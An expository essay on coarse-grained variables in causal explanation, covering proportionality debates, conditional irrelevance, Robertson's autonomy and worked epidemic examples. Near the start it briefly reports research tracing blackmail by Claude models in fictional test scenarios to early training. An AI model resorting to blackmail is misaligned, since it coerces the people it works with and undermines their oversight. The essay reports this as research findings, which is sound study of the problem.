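# Coarse-grained variables in explanations of complex systems and AI models

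## What it means to explain with a coarse-grained variable

When a system has many parts, people usually explain its behavior with a single quantity that summarizes them. They say, for example, that a gas expanded because it got hotter, that an epidemic grew because each case infected more than one other person on average, or that an AI model misbehaved because of the text it had processed.

None of the three sentences mentions a particular molecule, patient or document. The first cites temperature, which summarises the motion of some 10²³ molecules. The second cites the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. The third cites a broad feature of the text used to train a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text how to produce text of its own. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, gives a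 similar explanation. It traces blackmail by Anthropic's Claude models, in fictional test scenarios, largely to expectations from early training that later safety training had failed to override. Explanations like these can be excellent or badly misleading, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

### Many detailed states, one value

A *fine-grained variable*, such as the position of each molecule or the text of each training document, describes a system in detail. A *coarse-grained variable* is a many-to-one function of fine-grained variables, which means that it takes the same value for many different detailed states.

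For example, if three particles have speeds v₁, v₂ and v₃ in metres per second, their mean speed, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3, is a coarse-grained variable.

| State | Speeds (m/s) | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean squared speed (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400, 400, 400 | 400 | 160,000 |
| B | 300, 400, 500 | 400 | 166,667 |
| C | 100, 400, 700 | 400 | 220,000 |
| D | 400, 500, 500 | 467 | 220,000 |

States A, B and C differ in detail but have the same mean speed. Anyone who knows the three speeds can calculate the mean, but nobody can recover the speeds from a mean of 400. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, describe the same one-way relation between descriptions in general, where the finer description fixes the coarser one but never the reverse.

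The last column holds a second coarse variable, which groups the states differently, with C next to D. The difference matters for a gas because its temperature depends on the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. In a gas at equilibrium, mean speed and mean kinetic energy rise and fall together, so either can be used. Away from equilibrium they may not, as the table shows, and mean speed is then a poor guide to energy even though it summarizes speed accurately.

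Coarse-grained variables are easy to invent. As Robertson and Wilson point out, dropping a few decimal places from a measurement yields a new, coarser description, but nobody learns anything from it. The reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is more useful, but it too covers very different states. If ten people infect fifteen others, the average is 1.5 whether five of them infect two people each and five infect one each, or one person infects all fifteen.

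Physicists have worked this procedure out most fully for gases. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (Robertson, 2018) describes how they sort a gas's possible detailed states, or microstates, into macrostates, each with its own volume, temperature and pressure. Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate. In an older version, J. Willard Gibbs divided the space of possible states into small cells and averaged a probability distribution over each cell. This keeps the total probability in each cell but discards how it varies within the cell. Gibbs compared the process to a drop of ink spreading in a glass of water, which looks pale blue throughout to the naked eye even though a microscope would show thin threads of ink.

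Philosophers call it *multiple realizability* when different underlying arrangements amount to the same higher-level thing. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, revisits Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor's standard examples: money can consist of wampum, dollars or cheques, and pain can consist of different brain states. The three particles are a mild case, since every state in the table is at least a list of speeds, while money is an extreme one, since a shell bead and a cheque have almost nothing physical in common. Putnam and Fodor concluded that a detailed science would miss patterns that a coarser one captures. For instance, smoking causes lung cancer whichever of several carcinogens a cigarette contains, and a separate account of each chemical would not show what the cases share. Elliott Sober replied that the chemical details still explain, and that how much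 of them to cite is a matter of taste. Ross thinks Sober's reply fits a single smoker's cancer much better than it fits the general fact that smokers get cancer more often.

### Merging, omitting and idealising

Coarse-graining differs from simply leaving something out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish three operations that turn a detailed model into a simpler one. To *marginalise* is to drop a variable, as when somebody records the speeds of only the first two particles and omits the third. To *merge variables* is to treat several as one, so that the three speeds become a single variable whose value is a list such as (300, 400, 500). To *merge values* is to treat different values as the same, for instance every list with a mean of 400. Mean speed comes from merging the variables and then merging the values, so it still depends on all three particles.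 If the third speeds up by 30 m/s, the mean rises by 10 m/s, but a record of only the first two doesn't change.

Fields use the term "coarse-graining" differently. To derive the Boltzmann equation, which describes how a dilute gas evolves, physicists keep the statistics of a single particle and discard the correlations between particles. Robertson counts this step as coarse-graining, but in the vocabulary of Geiger and colleagues it is closer to marginalising.

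Coarse-graining differs from idealising, which means stating something false for convenience, as physicists do when they reason about frictionless planes and economists do when they reason about perfectly rational buyers. It is true that the mean speed in state C is 400, but anyone who calculates as if every particle moved at 400 is using a false statement, and so is idealising. Robertson separates the two by asking what happens when one puts the missing detail back. Adding friction to the frictionless plane makes the description more accurate. Adding the discarded detail to a coarse-grained description of a gas brings back the individual molecules but loses the useful equation for the summary quantity.

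Not everyone thinks this distinction holds in practice. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, discusses the maps of the Atlantic floor that the oceanographer Marie Tharp drew in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water, but doing so required her to draw the seabed as though sunlight fell on it, shadows included. She also exaggerated the heights by a factor of forty so that the mid-ocean ridge would show. Sánchez-Dorado also cites the philosopher Collin Rice, who argues that a model of development without the environment distorts the contribution of the genes. This is a fair objection to models whose parts interact, because dropping one part changes the apparent role of the others. It has less force against an average alone, which is true or false however it is used, though problems arise when someone treats the average as a cause.

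### From predicting to explaining

A falling barometer predicts storms but does not cause them, because low air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Suppose that storms follow 70 per cent of low readings and occur on 20 per cent of days overall. If someone pushes the needle to "low" on randomly chosen days, storms will still occur on only 20 per cent of those days. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | low) is 0.7 and P(storm | do(low)) is 0.2, where "do" means that somebody set the value rather than observed it.

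Setting a value in the right way is an *intervention*: a change that fixes a variable from outside and affects the outcome only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four exact conditions, from work by the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. For a change I to be an intervention on X, as a test of whether X causes Y:

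- I alone determines the value of X, overriding its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The second condition deals with placebos. Patients may recover because a doctor gave them a pill, even when the drug in it does nothing.

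A *causal model* puts such relationships into equations between variables. A variable is distinct from its values; temperature is a variable, and 330 kelvin is one of its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if someone has connected the gas, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks according to the flame, from 0 for raw to 3 for well done. With the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then intervenes and sets the flame to 1 by other means, such as kerosene and a match. To model this, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because intervening on a variable changes what lies downstream of it and nothing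 upstream.

The fact or pattern to be explained is called the *explanandum*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation, on the view philosophers call interventionism, needs a true causal generalisation and the actual value of the cause. From these we must be able to derive the explanandum and work out how it would have differed if the cause had taken another value.

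If a litre of gas under a freely moving piston is heated from 300 to 330 kelvin, it expands to 1.1 litres, because the piston keeps the pressure constant and the volume of such a gas is then proportional to its temperature. The same relationship gives 1.2 litres at 360 kelvin, and no expansion without heating. The epidemic works similarly. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a hundred cases lead to 150 and then 225; with 0.8, they would have led to 80 and then 64. The colour of the cylinder doesn't help explain the expansion, since repainting it would not change the volume. In an old example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

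Whether a coarse-grained variable is enough for an explanation depends on what is being explained. At constant pressure, the temperature is enough to explain why the gas expanded by a tenth, because once the temperature is fixed, further differences among the molecules don't affect the volume. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, calls this conditional irrelevance. But the temperature explains almost nothing about why a particular molecule struck the piston at a particular instant.

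### Language models and their training

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which shape how the model behaves as an assistant. These often include *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue training on a smaller set of texts, such as sample conversations, chosen for a purpose. They may also include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. All these stages adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

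*Data composition* is how much of each kind of text a training set contains, measured as shares or amounts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues describe one of their fine-tuning sets as about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an opportunity to behave badly, totaling 30 million tokens (words and fragments of words). This description is coarse-grained because an enormous number of collections of transcripts would fit it.

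The fine-grained facts about a language model are unusually easy to get. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but a model's developers can read every weight exactly and change any of them at will. Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system. But researchers still don't understand it. A model can have billions of weights, and reading just one billion of them aloud at one per second would take almost 32 years and bring a listener no closer to knowing why the model gave a certain answer. A complete list of the training documents wouldn't explain the answer either, because it doesn't show which documents made a difference.

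More time or faster computers would not obviously make coarse-grained variables unnecessary. Robertson argues that even if a machine could solve the equations for the 10²³ particles in a gas, the detail would obscure the regularities in gas behavior that physicists can now see.

### The world's part and ours

If people choose the summary, the explanation may seem partly their own creation. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, whom Robertson quotes, observed that whether entropy rises, when calculated with Gibbs's cells, depends on how large physicists decide to make them. Robertson rejects the usual defence, which is that the cells should be as fine as the instruments and no finer because measurements have limited precision. Physicists do not look up the resolution of their instruments before they choose a coarse-graining, and better microscopes would be unlikely to change the choice. Some measurable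 summaries also follow no usable law of their own.

Her example of a useless summary is the centre of mass of the population of Cambridge. Anyone with enough data could calculate it, but if the only way to predict its movement is to follow each resident, it adds nothing to what one knew from the residents. Morita (2023), in *A fine-grained distinction of coarse graining*, makes a related distinction in physics between coarse-graining that seems indispensable for showing a physical property and coarse-graining that merely changes how physicists describe the system.

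So our purposes matter at least once, when we choose what to explain. We can ask about a gas's volume or about the path of one molecule. Once we have chosen volume, whether temperature is enough to explain it depends on how gases behave, not on our preferences. Philosophers disagree about how much else depends on our purposes. Sober treats the amount of detail as a matter of taste, while Robertson and Wilson deliberately leave open whether levels of explanation are features of the world or tools that suit particular inquirers. Which facts about the world, and which about our purposes, make a coarse variable a good explanation?

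## Proportionality: how specific a cause should be

One proposal, which philosophers call *proportionality*, is that a cause should have the right amount of detail for its effect. The standard example comes from a 1992 paper by Stephen Yablo. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say she pecked because the target was red, or because it was scarlet.

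"Red" seems the better answer, because Sophie would also have pecked at crimson or maroon, and someone told only about scarlet wouldn't know that. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since she ignores blue and green targets.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this exact with the idea of *screening off*. One event screens off a second from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. If Suzy screams while throwing a rock through a window, the throw screens off the scream, because the window would have broken without the scream. A proportional cause then meets two conditions:

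- It is *required*: no less specific version of the cause screens it off from the effect.
- It is *enough*: the cause screens off every more specific version of itself.

"Red" meets both conditions. "Scarlet" fails the first, because Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Red therefore screens off scarlet. "Coloured" fails the second, because she would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red.

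Yablo was mainly interested in the mind. Suppose a person in pain winces, and would have winced even if their brain had produced the same pain in a different way. The pain then screens off the exact brain state, just as red screens off scarlet, and is the better candidate for the cause. This holds even though the brain state was sufficient for the wince, which may make the pain seem to have no causal role.

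### Whether "scarlet" is false or just worse

Interventionists have a reason to count scarlet as a cause of the pecking, although denying that it is one would be simplest. On Woodward's minimal condition, X causes Y if at least one intervention that changes X from one value to another would change Y. The scarlet claim passes because replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would stop the pecking. A stricter condition requires every way of making the same change to X to have the same result. The scarlet claim fails this condition because "not scarlet" includes both blue, which stops the pecking, and crimson, which doesn't. Woodward thinks neither condition is correct, but he generally uses the weaker because the stricter seems to make many ordinary causal claims false.

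Yablo's own position is hard to determine. *Superproportionality* presents the two conditions as requirements on every cause. But in the 1992 paper, which Rubenstein quotes in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, Yablo denies that proportionality is necessary for causation and holds only that the more proportional of two candidates is normally preferable.

Some philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, hold that a disproportionate cause is not a cause. A serious problem for this view is that it seems to imply that drinking hemlock did not cause Socrates' death, since he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the view by arguing that people who say drinking hemlock caused his death assume that drinking was the only way he might have consumed the poison. On that assumption, the only alternative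 to drinking hemlock is consuming none, so the cause is proportional to its effect. The claim is then true, but its truth depends on which alternatives the speaker has in mind.

Others think that the preference for "red" comes only from the norms of good conversation. According to Thomas Bontly, mentioning scarlet suggests that the shade mattered. That is probably part of the reason, but someone who knows that red was the cause also knows more about the pigeon than someone who knows only about scarlet, because they can predict what Sophie will do when she sees crimson.

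It is uncertain how widely people share the preference. When Woodward wrote *Proportionality* (2021), he knew of no study that had asked ordinary people about red and scarlet. The only relevant experiments he knew of, published by Lien and Cheng in 2000, found that a preference of this kind strongly influenced people's judgments.

### Repairing the definition

Yablo's definition compares events. Woodward restated the idea for variables, such as weight or dose, which can take many values. Under his 2010 version, condition (P), the relationship between cause and effect should (a) convey accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and (b) convey only that information, so that every change in the cause changes the effect.

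A variable with the values "red" and "not red" satisfies (P). A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails clause (a), because it implies that crimson would stop the pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade fails clause (b), because a change from scarlet to crimson makes no difference. So far, (P) gives the result most people want.

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) gives a counterexample to (P) using a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so each value of the cause corresponds to a different value of the effect, and (P) gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet" as the cause.

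In almost any case, we can build a variable that satisfies (P) by taking what happened in as much detail as we like and adding one equally detailed alternative that would have changed the outcome. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever a weight of at least 20 grams rests on its back, and somebody puts 30 grams there. A variable with the values "30 grams" and "10 grams" satisfies (P) just as well as one with the values "at least 20 grams" and "less than 20 grams", although it leaves out the threshold.

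McDonald would exclude these variables from the start because she requires a variable's values to cover every relevant possibility. A variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" is acceptable near a paint factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips. Anywhere else, a chip might be beige or olive green, so she would rule the variable out.

A second counterexample concerns clause (b). Shapiro and Sober (2012), in *Against proportionality*, take the requirement to be that a causal statement should contain no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. They then imagine a quantity Y that depends on X in such a way that X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. One such function is Y = X² − 25X + 72:

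- 3² − 25 × 3 + 72 = 9 − 75 + 72 = 6
- 22² − 25 × 22 + 72 = 484 − 550 + 72 = 6

Suppose X is actually 3. X didn't have to be 3 for Y to be 6, since 22 would have given the same result. But it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6, or to fault the equation because its curve changes direction. Many real relationships have curves like this; for example, a plant may grow equally badly with too little water and with too much.

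Woodward accepted both counterexamples. In his later work he distinguishes *falsity*, where a causal claim implies a dependence that does not exist, from *omission*, where it leaves out a dependence that does exist. Standard interventionist conditions already deal with falsity, so proportionality adds a concern with omission. His replacement, (P*), applies to claims that all meet the minimal condition for causation. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claim that more fully shows how the effect depends on its causes.

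Suppose a paint chart has 100 shades, 20 of which are red. We can compare the cause variables by counting the shades for which each one correctly predicts whether Sophie pecks.

| Values of the cause variable | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red; not red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Scarlet; not scarlet | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Scarlet; cyan | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| One value per shade, with a list of those she pecks at | 100 | 0 | 0 |

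In the second row, "not scarlet" is a rule that covers all 99 other shades, and it is wrong for the 19 that are red. A weaker reading requires only that some other shade would stop her. On that reading the claim is not false, but it doesn't settle what she would do for any of the 99 shades. "Red" does better than "scarlet" on both readings, and it also does better than "scarlet or cyan", which (P) could not distinguish from "red". Shapiro and Sober's function is not a problem for (P*), because the whole equation gives the right Y for every X.

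The counts also show why Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A variable that covered 60 shades correctly would be better than one that covered two and worse than one that covered them all. Truth doesn't come in degrees like this, which is one reason he doesn't make proportionality a condition of truth.

Woodward applies (P*) only to explanations that somebody can actually produce. Otherwise fundamental physics might be preferred to every other explanation, on the ground that everything else follows from it in principle. His example is Richard Feynman, who remarked in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. Feynman had helped create the theory that governs electrons, and he presumably believed that superconductivity followed from it. He lacked an account of what superconductivity depends on, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer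 later supplied.

### The lumping objection

If covering more possibilities makes a cause better, it is not obvious where to stop. Franklin-Hall turns this worry into an argument against interventionism:

1. To exclude "scarlet or cyan", interventionists must prefer variables that cover more of the circumstances in which the effect would or would not occur.
2. Almost every effect can come about in several unrelated ways. Sophie might also peck if somebody offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with an electric current.
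3. Interventionists accept as a variable anything that can take at least two values. They must therefore accept one whose values are "red target or food or tickling or brain stimulation" and "none of these".
4. This lumped variable matches pecking one to one, and it covers more circumstances than "red or not red" does.
5. So whatever makes red better than scarlet also makes the lumped variable better than red.
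6. But the lumped variable is a worse explanation, because it leaves open what actually happened to Sophie.

Franklin-Hall's more realistic case is a fall in the number of rabbits. An ecologist would normally cite a rise in foxes. By the same reasoning, the ideal cause would be "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens". No ecologist explains anything this way, and she says that such causes induce "explanatory hypoxia".

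Woodward replies that step 5 fails because the lumped variable captures less of the dependence. He starts from the difference between a variable and its values. The values of one variable exclude each other. For example, a cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms. The values of separate variables can occur in any combination. Scarlet and crimson exclude each other, so they are values of a single colour variable. A red target and a tickle can occur together, separately or not at all, so they need separate variables.

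Four yes-or-no variables, for target, food, tickling and stimulation, have 16 possible combinations, and the lumped variable gives 15 of them the same value. This does no harm as long as each cause works. But if somebody blindfolds Sophie, a red target no longer makes her peck, while tickling still does. A causal diagram with four arrows can represent this change by removing the arrow from target to pecking. The lumped diagram has only one arrow, so it can't show that one cause has stopped working while the others still work. Researchers fitting a statistical model would likewise normally enter colour and tickling as separate predictors.

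This rule would be far too strong if it banned merging any things that can change separately. It would rule out temperature, because one molecule can speed up while another does not. Woodward clearly doesn't intend that, since he accepts temperature as a summary wherever conditional irrelevance holds. Merging red targets and tickling is a problem because it hides differences that do affect the pecking, as the blindfold case shows. Woodward offers no general rule for when merging is safe.

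Franklin-Hall had anticipated part of this reply. If several variables may together cover the possibilities, she argued, then "scarlet or cyan" can be one of them as easily as red can. Woodward's distinction partly blocks this argument. The other 98 shades cannot each become a separate variable alongside "scarlet or cyan", because a target that is scarlet cannot also be olive. But the distinction does not rule out a single variable that lists every shade, and Woodward concedes the point in that case.

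### Blanchard's defence

Woodward's reply concerns what makes Sophie peck in general, but Franklin-Hall's complaint was also about single events. Blanchard (2020) addresses these in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*. He argues that, for an interventionist, the purpose of explaining an event is to identify changes that would have prevented it.

When Sophie pecked at a scarlet target and nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated her, "scarlet rather than cyan" implies that a cyan target would have prevented the pecking. "Red" implies that any non-red target, including a cyan one, would have prevented it, so "red" is better without any loss. Moving from "red" to the lumped variable does lose information. "Red" implies that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking, while the lumped variable implies only that Sophie would not have pecked if all four causes had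 been absent.

Blanchard therefore gives credit for wider coverage only when the added circumstances are *alternatives* to the original ones, meaning that the two cannot occur together. This removes the reason for preferring the lumped variable. To make the lumped variable worse, he adds a principle he calls Specificity, which counts against an explanation that mixes the factor someone could have changed to prevent the event with separate factors that would have made no difference.

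He illustrates both principles with a window. Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken the glass. "She threw it faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than "she threw it at 3.8 rather than 2", because it covers all the other speeds too. Adding "or a bomb went off nearby" makes the explanation worse, because a listener might conclude that removing a bomb would have saved the window, when there was no bomb.

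One difficulty is that "a red target" may itself lump different things together. The target might have been a red tile or a red shirt, and someone can change the colour of one without changing the other. Blanchard answers that the phrase refers to the particular object Sophie saw, and that changing the colour of that object would have prevented the pecking. This answer is convincing for a tile but helps less with a cause such as a rise in the number of foxes, which involves no single object.

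### What remains disputed

Both defences depend on distinguishing separate causes from different versions of the same cause. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, Rubenstein thinks neither yet does this well enough. Woodward needs precise criteria for when two causal pathways are distinct, and Blanchard's criterion may class many ordinary causes as lumps.

An older idea is that causes must be *natural* in David Lewis's sense, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world, unlike properties such as "red or tickled". Woodward and Blanchard avoid this requirement because they want an account of explanation with as little metaphysics as possible, and Franklin-Hall is also wary of it. Rubenstein finds naturalness no more mysterious than laws of nature, but doubts that it always gives the right answer. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and yellow things. Physicists then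 discover that red and yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye cannot distinguish from other photons. "Red or yellow" would then be a more natural category, but it would explain the pecking no better than before.

Two other cases also raise problems. Few people would think "Socrates died because he drank some poison" improves on "Socrates died because he drank hemlock", even though it is more general and isn't an obvious list like Franklin-Hall's. A cause can also match an effect perfectly while including something irrelevant. Black holes exist in every situation that we would ordinarily consider, so "the target was red and black holes exist" matches pecking exactly as well as "the target was red" does. Counting right answers, as in the table above, can't distinguish these two causes, but Yablo's screening-off test can, because Sophie would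 still have pecked at a red target if there had been no black holes.

### When a coarse variable will do

"Red or not red" and the shade-by-shade list both give 100 right answers, the most in the table, so neither is better by (P*). Woodward accepts this result. The list is less economical because it separates shades that make no difference to the pecking, but it also shows which shades those are, so it leaves nothing out. (P*) therefore allows a coarse-grained variable but doesn't require one.

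Kinney and Lombrozo's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* gives the parallel example of a light with both an on-off switch and a ten-position dial. Five of the dial's positions turn the light on, and the other five turn it off. The switch and the dial give equally complete control over the light, so both are as proportional as a cause can be.

Some critics want a reason to prefer coarse-grained causes, not just permission to use them. Blanchard is not convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example should make us give up the claim that "red" is better than the list. Rubenstein thinks Woodward has abandoned the original hope of showing that high-level explanations are superior, and Franklin-Hall had already argued that interventionism makes them worse than detailed ones. Kinney and Lombrozo object that (P*) never gives a reason to discard information about the effect, although people do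 so whenever they say that smoking causes cancer and ignore the brand. For causes that only change probabilities, Kinney has argued that someone making a decision may have no reason to seek the finer information.

"Red" and the list are also equally good only if we are asking just whether Sophie pecks. Suppose she pecks 30 times a minute at scarlet and 10 times a minute at maroon, and we want to explain the rate. "Red" now covers shades with different effects, so the shade-by-shade variable is better. Similarly, suppose a platform that collapses under any load above 1,000 kilograms is holding 600. "Less than 1,000 kilograms" is enough to explain why it is still standing, but we need the actual load to explain how far it bends.

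For this reason, Woodward insists that (P*) gives no definite result until someone specifies what is to be explained. He grants that proportionality therefore depends partly on the investigator's interests, and thinks any theory of explanation must allow this.

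## When fine detail can be left out, and why some systems allow it

Suppose a lift will not move when its load exceeds 600 kilograms. We can explain why it is stuck by citing the passengers' total weight, without saying what each of them weighs. The individual weights affect the lift only through their total. At 640 kilograms, the lift will not move whether eight passengers weigh 80 kilograms each or four weigh 60 and four weigh 100.

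Like the temperature of the gas under the piston, the total weight makes further detail irrelevant. Woodward defines this *conditional irrelevance* by what would happen under interventions. Let X be the coarse variable (the total weight), Y the fine-grained variables (each passenger's weight) and E the explanandum (whether the lift moves). Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X when:

- some intervention on X would change E;
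- some intervention on Y would change E;
- once an intervention has set X to a value, no further intervention on Y that is compatible with that value would change E.

The second condition excludes details that never mattered. For example, the colour of the passengers' coats doesn't affect the lift, whatever the load, so it is irrelevant even without a summary.

Records of past journeys can't replace the interventions. Suppose the lift serves an office where everyone weighs 70 kilograms. It always moves with eight people (560 kilograms) and never with nine (630), so anyone who studies the records will conclude that only the number of passengers matters. But if eight rugby players of 100 kilograms each got in, the lift would not move. The records don't show this because the passengers' weights never varied.

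### Why multiple realizability is not enough

The number of passengers is a coarse variable too. Many different lists of weights are compatible with "eight passengers", so the number is multiply realizable, as money and pain are. But the lift moves with eight people who weigh 70 kilograms each and doesn't move with eight who weigh 85. Multiple realizability requires only that different detailed states share a coarse value, while the much stronger condition of conditional irrelevance requires all the states that share the value to have the same effect on the explanandum.

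Different brain states that amount to the same mental state might still have different effects on behavior, and then a psychologist would need to know which one a person was in. So the fact that different brain states can amount to the same mental state does not show that psychology, for example, is independent of brain science, although philosophers have often argued that it does.

Conditional irrelevance, like proportionality, depends on what is being explained. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward gives the example of a nerve cell. The voltage across the cell's membrane is enough to explain the overall shape of the electrical pulse it fires, and the arrangement of individual charged particles adds nothing, but explaining what happens in the cell's branches takes more than that voltage. Likewise, chemists can ignore the forces inside a nucleus because it affects chemical reactions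 mainly through its mass and charge, but those forces are needed to explain radioactive decay.

### Weaker forms

Complete irrelevance is an ideal case. All the molecules in a box of gas could by chance be moving to the left, and the gas would then pile up at one end, whatever its temperature. Woodward therefore allows a weaker version in which the details are irrelevant for *almost all* detailed states. He says the exceptions for a gas have measure zero, meaning they take up no share of the possible states, as a single point takes up no length on a line. For a real gas, it would be safer to say they take up a minute share, since even 100 independently moving molecules have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 10³⁰, of all being in the left half of a box.

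In other weaker versions, the details may be irrelevant only for values within some interval, perhaps the values that usually occur. The details may also matter only briefly, if fast fluctuations die away before they affect anything we want to explain. Or the coarse variable may account for most but not all of the variation in the outcome. Woodward points out that each of these concessions allows some ambiguous manipulation, where setting the coarse variable to the same value can have different effects.

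### Robertson's generalised autonomy

Without quantum mechanics atoms would not be stable, and there would be no animals or rocks. Yet its discovery changed very little in ecology or geology. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, asks how physics can underlie these sciences and still matter so little to the people who practise them. Her answer extends Woodward's idea from causes to laws and equations of motion, and she states it in probabilities. A large-scale fact A is autonomous from a detailed fact b, given another large-scale fact B, if:

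- P(A | b) > P(A), so the detail is relevant on its own;
- P(A | B and b) = P(A | B), at least approximately, so the detail adds nothing once we know B.

Water in a kettle boils when it reaches 100°C. The motion of its molecules affects whether it boils, but at a given temperature it doesn't matter which molecule is moving at which speed.

Robertson also uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. One pattern, the glider, moves diagonally by one cell every four steps. From a glider's current position, we can predict that it will be ten cells further on in 40 steps, without calculating what any individual cell will do. The prediction fails if the glider runs into debris, and whether it does depends on the detailed state of the grid. Robertson calls the starting states that lead to such failures *deviant microstates*, a term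 from statistical mechanics, and deals with them by adding a background condition, such as that the glider's path is clear.

This remedy needs limits, because adding enough conditions could make almost any summary work. "Eight passengers" would make the individual weights irrelevant if we added that everyone weighs 80 kilograms. The condition on the glider is more useful because it covers many grids and we can check it without working out the future of every cell.

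Robertson thinks autonomy from physics is partial and applies to particular facts, not whole sciences. In her view, many philosophers have wrongly assumed that a science must be either completely independent of physics or only apparently independent. Evolutionary biology can explain, without quantum mechanics, why European robins migrate, but she argues that biologists need quantum mechanics to explain how the robins find their way.

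### One reproduction number, two questions

In an epidemic, for example, much can depend on which outcome we choose to explain. Suppose the reproduction number is 3. We might want to explain why an outbreak that began with one traveller died out, or why a major outbreak infected 94 per cent of a city.

Let q be the probability that the chain of infections started by one case dies out. If that case infects n people, all n of their chains must die out as well, which has probability qⁿ. If pₙ is the probability of infecting exactly n people, then

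q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

If everyone is equally infectious and passes on the disease at random, the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. The sum on the right is then e^(−3(1−q)), and the equation holds when q is about 0.06, since e^(−3 × 0.94) ≈ 0.06. The outbreak therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of dying out.

In practice some people infect far more others than most do. James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the Effect of Individual Variation on Disease Emergence*, modelled this by giving each person their own expected number of infections. The number of people each case infects then follows a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, the dispersion k. The smaller k is, the more unequal the cases are. For the 2003 outbreak of SARS in Singapore they estimated k at 0.16. The equation becomes

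q = (1 + 3(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

and with k = 0.16 the solution is about 0.76. We can check this by putting 0.76 into the right-hand side, which gives 5.5^(−0.16) ≈ 0.76. The average is still 3, but 62 per cent of cases now infect nobody, so the first case will often be the last.

Now take the major outbreak. Suppose that everyone is equally susceptible and that people mix at random in a city of N people, of whom a share z eventually catch the disease. An infected person who would pass it to v people in a city with no immunity has a chance of v/N of infecting any particular resident. To escape, a resident must avoid infection by every one of them, and the probability of this is very close to

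e^(−(sum of all the v's)/N)

The zN infected people have v's that average 3, so their v's sum to 3zN. The share who escape infection is therefore 1 − z = e^(−3z), which gives z ≈ 0.94. Only the sum of the v's appears in the calculation, so the result is the same whether everyone contributes 3 or a few people contribute most of the total.

| How secondary cases vary (average 3) | Cases that infect nobody | Chance that one case's outbreak dies out | Share infected in a major outbreak |
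|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5% | 6% | 94% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.87 | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.27 | 51% | 65% | 94% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.16 | 62% | 76% | 94% |

The middle rows use more recent estimates of k. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, a review of 9,591 cases from 259 studies, put k at 0.27 for COVID-19, with 67 per cent of cases infecting nobody and an average well below 3 infections per case. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* shows how uncertain these estimates are. Leaving out the last case in each chain, who may have infected people nobody traced, raised its estimates of k about tenfold and brought the median for SARS to 0.87. With the reproduction number held at 3, varying k this much greatly changes the chance that an outbreak dies out, but not the final share infected.

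The reproduction number is enough to explain the size of a major outbreak, but not why an outbreak failed to become major. The variation can also matter less if the question changes slightly. If 20 travellers start separate chains of infection, the disease fails to take hold only if all 20 chains die out. Even with k = 0.16, the chance of this is 0.76²⁰, or about 0.4 per cent, so the reproduction number comes close to explaining why the disease took hold.

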